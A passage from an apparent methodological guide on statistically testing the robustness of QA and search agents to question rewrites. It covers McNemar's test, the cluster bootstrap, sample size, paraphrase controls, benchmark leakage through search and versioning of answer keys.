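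The test ignores pairs in which the system got both questions right or both wrong, because they don't affect the difference in accuracy. Let g be the number of pairs with only the original right, and h the number with only the rewrite right. If the system were equally accurate on both kinds of question, each of these g + h pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The exact test asks how often that many fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. McNemar's original version approximates this with the statistic

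(g − h)² / (g + h),

which the evaluator compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, both systems fell from 80% to 70%. System A had g = 12 and h = 2. Fourteen fair coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about 1.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. System B had g = 28 and h = 18, and 46 tosses give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The 10-point drop is therefore fairly good evidence of a real loss of accuracy in A, but weak evidence of one in B.

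This doesn't make B more robust, because McNemar's test compares only the two accuracies. B's consistency is lower because of its 46 split pairs. A system that answered only the original correctly in half the pairs and only the rewrite correctly in the other half would have a consistency of zero, but the test would detect no drop in accuracy.

### Resampling whole questions

McNemar's test requires one result per question in each condition. If there are several runs, or several rewrites of one original question, the evaluator can instead use a paired cluster bootstrap, as Zhang and colleagues did for the intervals in their main results.

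1. Put everything about one original question in a single record: all the clean runs and all the runs with nearby evidence, or all the answers to q and to each of its rewrites.
2. Work out the change for each question. If an agent was right in three of three clean runs and one of three runs with nearby evidence, the change is −67 points.
3. Draw as many records as there are questions, at random and with replacement. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each brings all its runs with it.
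4. Calculate the average change for this sample.
5. Repeat many times, sort the averages, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 samples of 100 questions. The same procedure works for consistency, RAA and the repetition rate if step 4 recalculates the whole score. To compare two agents, the evaluator draws the same questions for both and subtracts one agent's change from the other's.

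Running a system three times on each of 100 questions does not give 300 independent results, because runs on the same question tend to agree. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For a typical model, treating all 495 runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

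Questions can also depend on each other. DROP has many questions about each passage, and a system that misreads a passage may fail several of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error on DROP of 0.44 points with questions treated as independent and 1.34 points with questions grouped by passage. When questions share passages, the evaluator should draw whole passages in step 3. Miller also recommends printing the number of questions and the number of groups next to each score, so that readers can see how much independent evidence supports it.

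### More questions or more runs

The interval for the largest drop that Zhang and colleagues found extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The table's figures hold if new questions vary as much as the first 100 did and each still gets three runs per condition.

| Questions | 95% interval around the drop |
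|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.7 points |
| 200 | ±4.7 |
| 400 | ±3.3 |
| 1,600 | ±1.7 |

An evaluator planning a test usually aims to detect a real drop 80% of the time. That takes 100 such questions if the drop is about 9.5 points and about 360 if it is 5 points.

Running the same questions more often is easier than writing and checking new ones, but there is a limit to how much it helps. The variance of the average change is

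(Q + W/K) / N,

where N is the number of questions and K the number of runs in each condition. W is the variance between runs on the same question, and Q is how much the true change varies from one question to another. Increasing K shrinks only W/K. Increasing N shrinks everything.

How much extra runs help depends on which part of the variance is larger. For single scores, Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For differences between models on the same questions, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the variance between runs was usually the larger part. These findings are compatible because a hard question lowers both scores in a comparison, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels, while the randomness of each run doesn't. A comparison of clean and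 augmented runs is also paired, so extra runs may help it more than Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest.

Repeated runs still don't replace additional questions. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, with Q = 1/9 and W = 1/3. Running each model ten times per question instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, but using the same total of ten runs' worth of answers on 1,980 different questions, each answered once, would lower it to 4.2.

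With three runs, Q and W/K are equal in this example. If they were also equal in Zhang and colleagues' test, unlimited runs on their 100 questions would narrow the interval from ±6.7 to ±4.7, about the same as three runs on 200 questions.

The best number of runs also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for this number, which gives about three runs on their benchmark if a new verified problem costs 25 times as much as a run. Search agents take many steps per question, so their runs may be expensive enough to justify fewer, but estimating W requires at least two.

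Miller advises against reducing the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because this changes the system under test. It also may not reduce the total variance. In a true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, so the total for a single run stays the same.

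Results for each edit type are based on fewer questions, so they need more caution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard formula for error bars usually makes them much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact tests are safer for a group of 80 questions.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Five edit types and two agents make ten tests. If there were no real drops and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison, including those the evaluator might not have planned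 to report. It can also resample whole questions.

### Controls that keep the answer

A drop on answer-changing rewrites doesn't by itself show that a system ignored the change in meaning, because some systems give different answers whenever the wording changes. The evaluator can check for this by also testing the system on an answer-preserving paraphrase of each question. Aster lost 2 points on paraphrases and 24 on answer-changing rewrites, so sensitivity to wording explains little of the second drop. If a system lost 20 points on paraphrases and 24 on answer-changing rewrites, sensitivity to wording could explain most of the second drop, and its developer should start with the paraphrases.

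Answer-preserving edits lower accuracy often enough to make this control necessary. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks after replacing words with synonyms or changing the sentence structure. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and structural changes by 1.64. The synonym drop was significant at p < 0.001 on McNemar's test for 22 of the 23 models. But with more than 15,000 questions, even a drop of 0.9 points met that threshold, so a report needs to give the size of the drop as well as its p-value.

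Some of the 7.72 points may come from faulty controls. In one of Kostić and colleagues' examples, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The paraphrase changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of Maslow's theory, so even a model that has learned the theory well could reasonably be less likely to choose it. The evaluator should therefore audit the controls too and report their validity rate. Otherwise, bad paraphrases can make a system look generally unstable and hide a real failure to respond to changes in meaning.

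Rankings were more stable than scores on MMLU, where the order of the models barely changed. They were less stable on SQuAD, where GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th place to 9th after the changes to sentence structure. A lead of a few places on the original questions may therefore depend on their exact wording.

The kind of control matters as well. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) ran ten models as agents on mathematics problems and HotpotQA, and counted how often an edit changed an agent's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. It used five kinds of edit, all meant to keep the correct answer. It calls paraphrases and synonym swaps "meaning-bearing" edits because they alter the words that carry the content, and it calls reordering, reformatting and adding an irrelevant sentence "presentation" edits. When the two groups were matched by how much text had changed, meaning-bearing edits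 changed answers 19.69 percentage points more often, and the gap was in the same direction in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and setup.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. Without the Qwen models it was 11.10 points, which implies about 40 points for the Qwen combinations. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and another checked them, so some paraphrases may have accidentally changed the question's meaning.

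Even the smaller gap matters if an evaluator's only control is a change of layout. The system may pass that control easily, and the evaluator will then attribute the whole drop to the changed answer when much of it comes from the changed words. A fair control replaces about as many words as the answer-changing rewrite does, in the same part of the question if possible. Zhang and Guo also object to pooling different edits into one robustness score. A system that is sensitive to layout may need only a standard prompt format, which won't help one that is sensitive to wording.

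For systems that read a supplied passage, real human edits can serve as controls. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, replaced benchmark passages with later revisions from Wikipedia, keeping the question and requiring that the recorded answer still appear in the text. Older reading models trained on SQuAD lost at most about 3% of their F1 score. Among newer language models, the largest loss was 28.28%, for Falcon-7B-Instruct. However, the newer models were tested on a set built from questions that the older models had failed after the edit, so this result comes from a stress test and doesn't show the effect of an ordinary Wikipedia edit. Three annotators confirmed that people could still answer the question in 86% of 210 such failures.

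An edit's location seems to matter more than its size. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that the older models still got right, and in 34.5% of those they got wrong. Controls that keep that sentence unchanged will therefore tend to make a system look more stable than it is.

### Keeping the test usable

A robustness test can lose its value after publication because search agents can find its questions online, even if they never saw them in training. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of leak in six medical benchmarks: pages that reveal the benchmark's name or similar details, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answers to almost a quarter of the questions.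 Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised measured performance by up to 4%.

Leaks can distort a comparison between originals and rewrites in either direction. If the original and its answer are online but the rewrite isn't, clean accuracy rises and the system looks more brittle than it is. An agent working on q' may also find the page about q and wrongly answer a. If the rewrites leak too, the system looks more robust than it is. The evaluator should save every search query and page the agent reads, then search them for the text of q and q'. Wang and colleagues also had a model check the pages for leaked answers. On one benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had found, with no false alarms.

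They also recommend running agents in an isolated environment and keeping test questions private or generating new ones. One practical option is to split the rewrites at random and publish only half. The halves should be equally difficult, so if a later system does clearly better on the public half, the likely reason is a leak or training on the test.

The planted pages should stay off the open web, even though they are true, because they could mislead agents in other people's tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a controlled index to study how a real search engine would rank such pages.

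Developers can also train a system on the types of edit used in a test without seeing any of the test questions. Geva and colleagues added automatically generated rewrites to the training data of several systems. On the approved HotpotQA rewrites, READER's F1 rose from 58.1 to 89.1, above its 82.7 on the original questions, and its consistency rose from 39.6% to 65.6%. But training on the DROP rewrites barely changed scores on the contrast set that Gardner and colleagues' experts had written by hand, where TASE went from 60.4 to 61.1 and UnifiedQA from 30 to 29.6. The systems had mostly learned to handle the six types of edit in the training data. A report should state whether a system's developers trained it on similar rewrites, if known, and the test should include at least one type of edit they are unlikely to have used.

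Facts change too. Suppose q asks who holds a record and q' asks who held it before. If the earlier holder wins it back, b becomes the correct answer to q and should no longer count as an error. Questions with fixed dates are safer, but sources still correct old figures and discographies. The evaluator should store the source and date of each check, recheck both questions before each new round of testing, and give the revised set a new version number. Scores from different versions aren't comparable unless the evaluator reruns the older systems or, where only the answer key has changed, rescores their saved answers.
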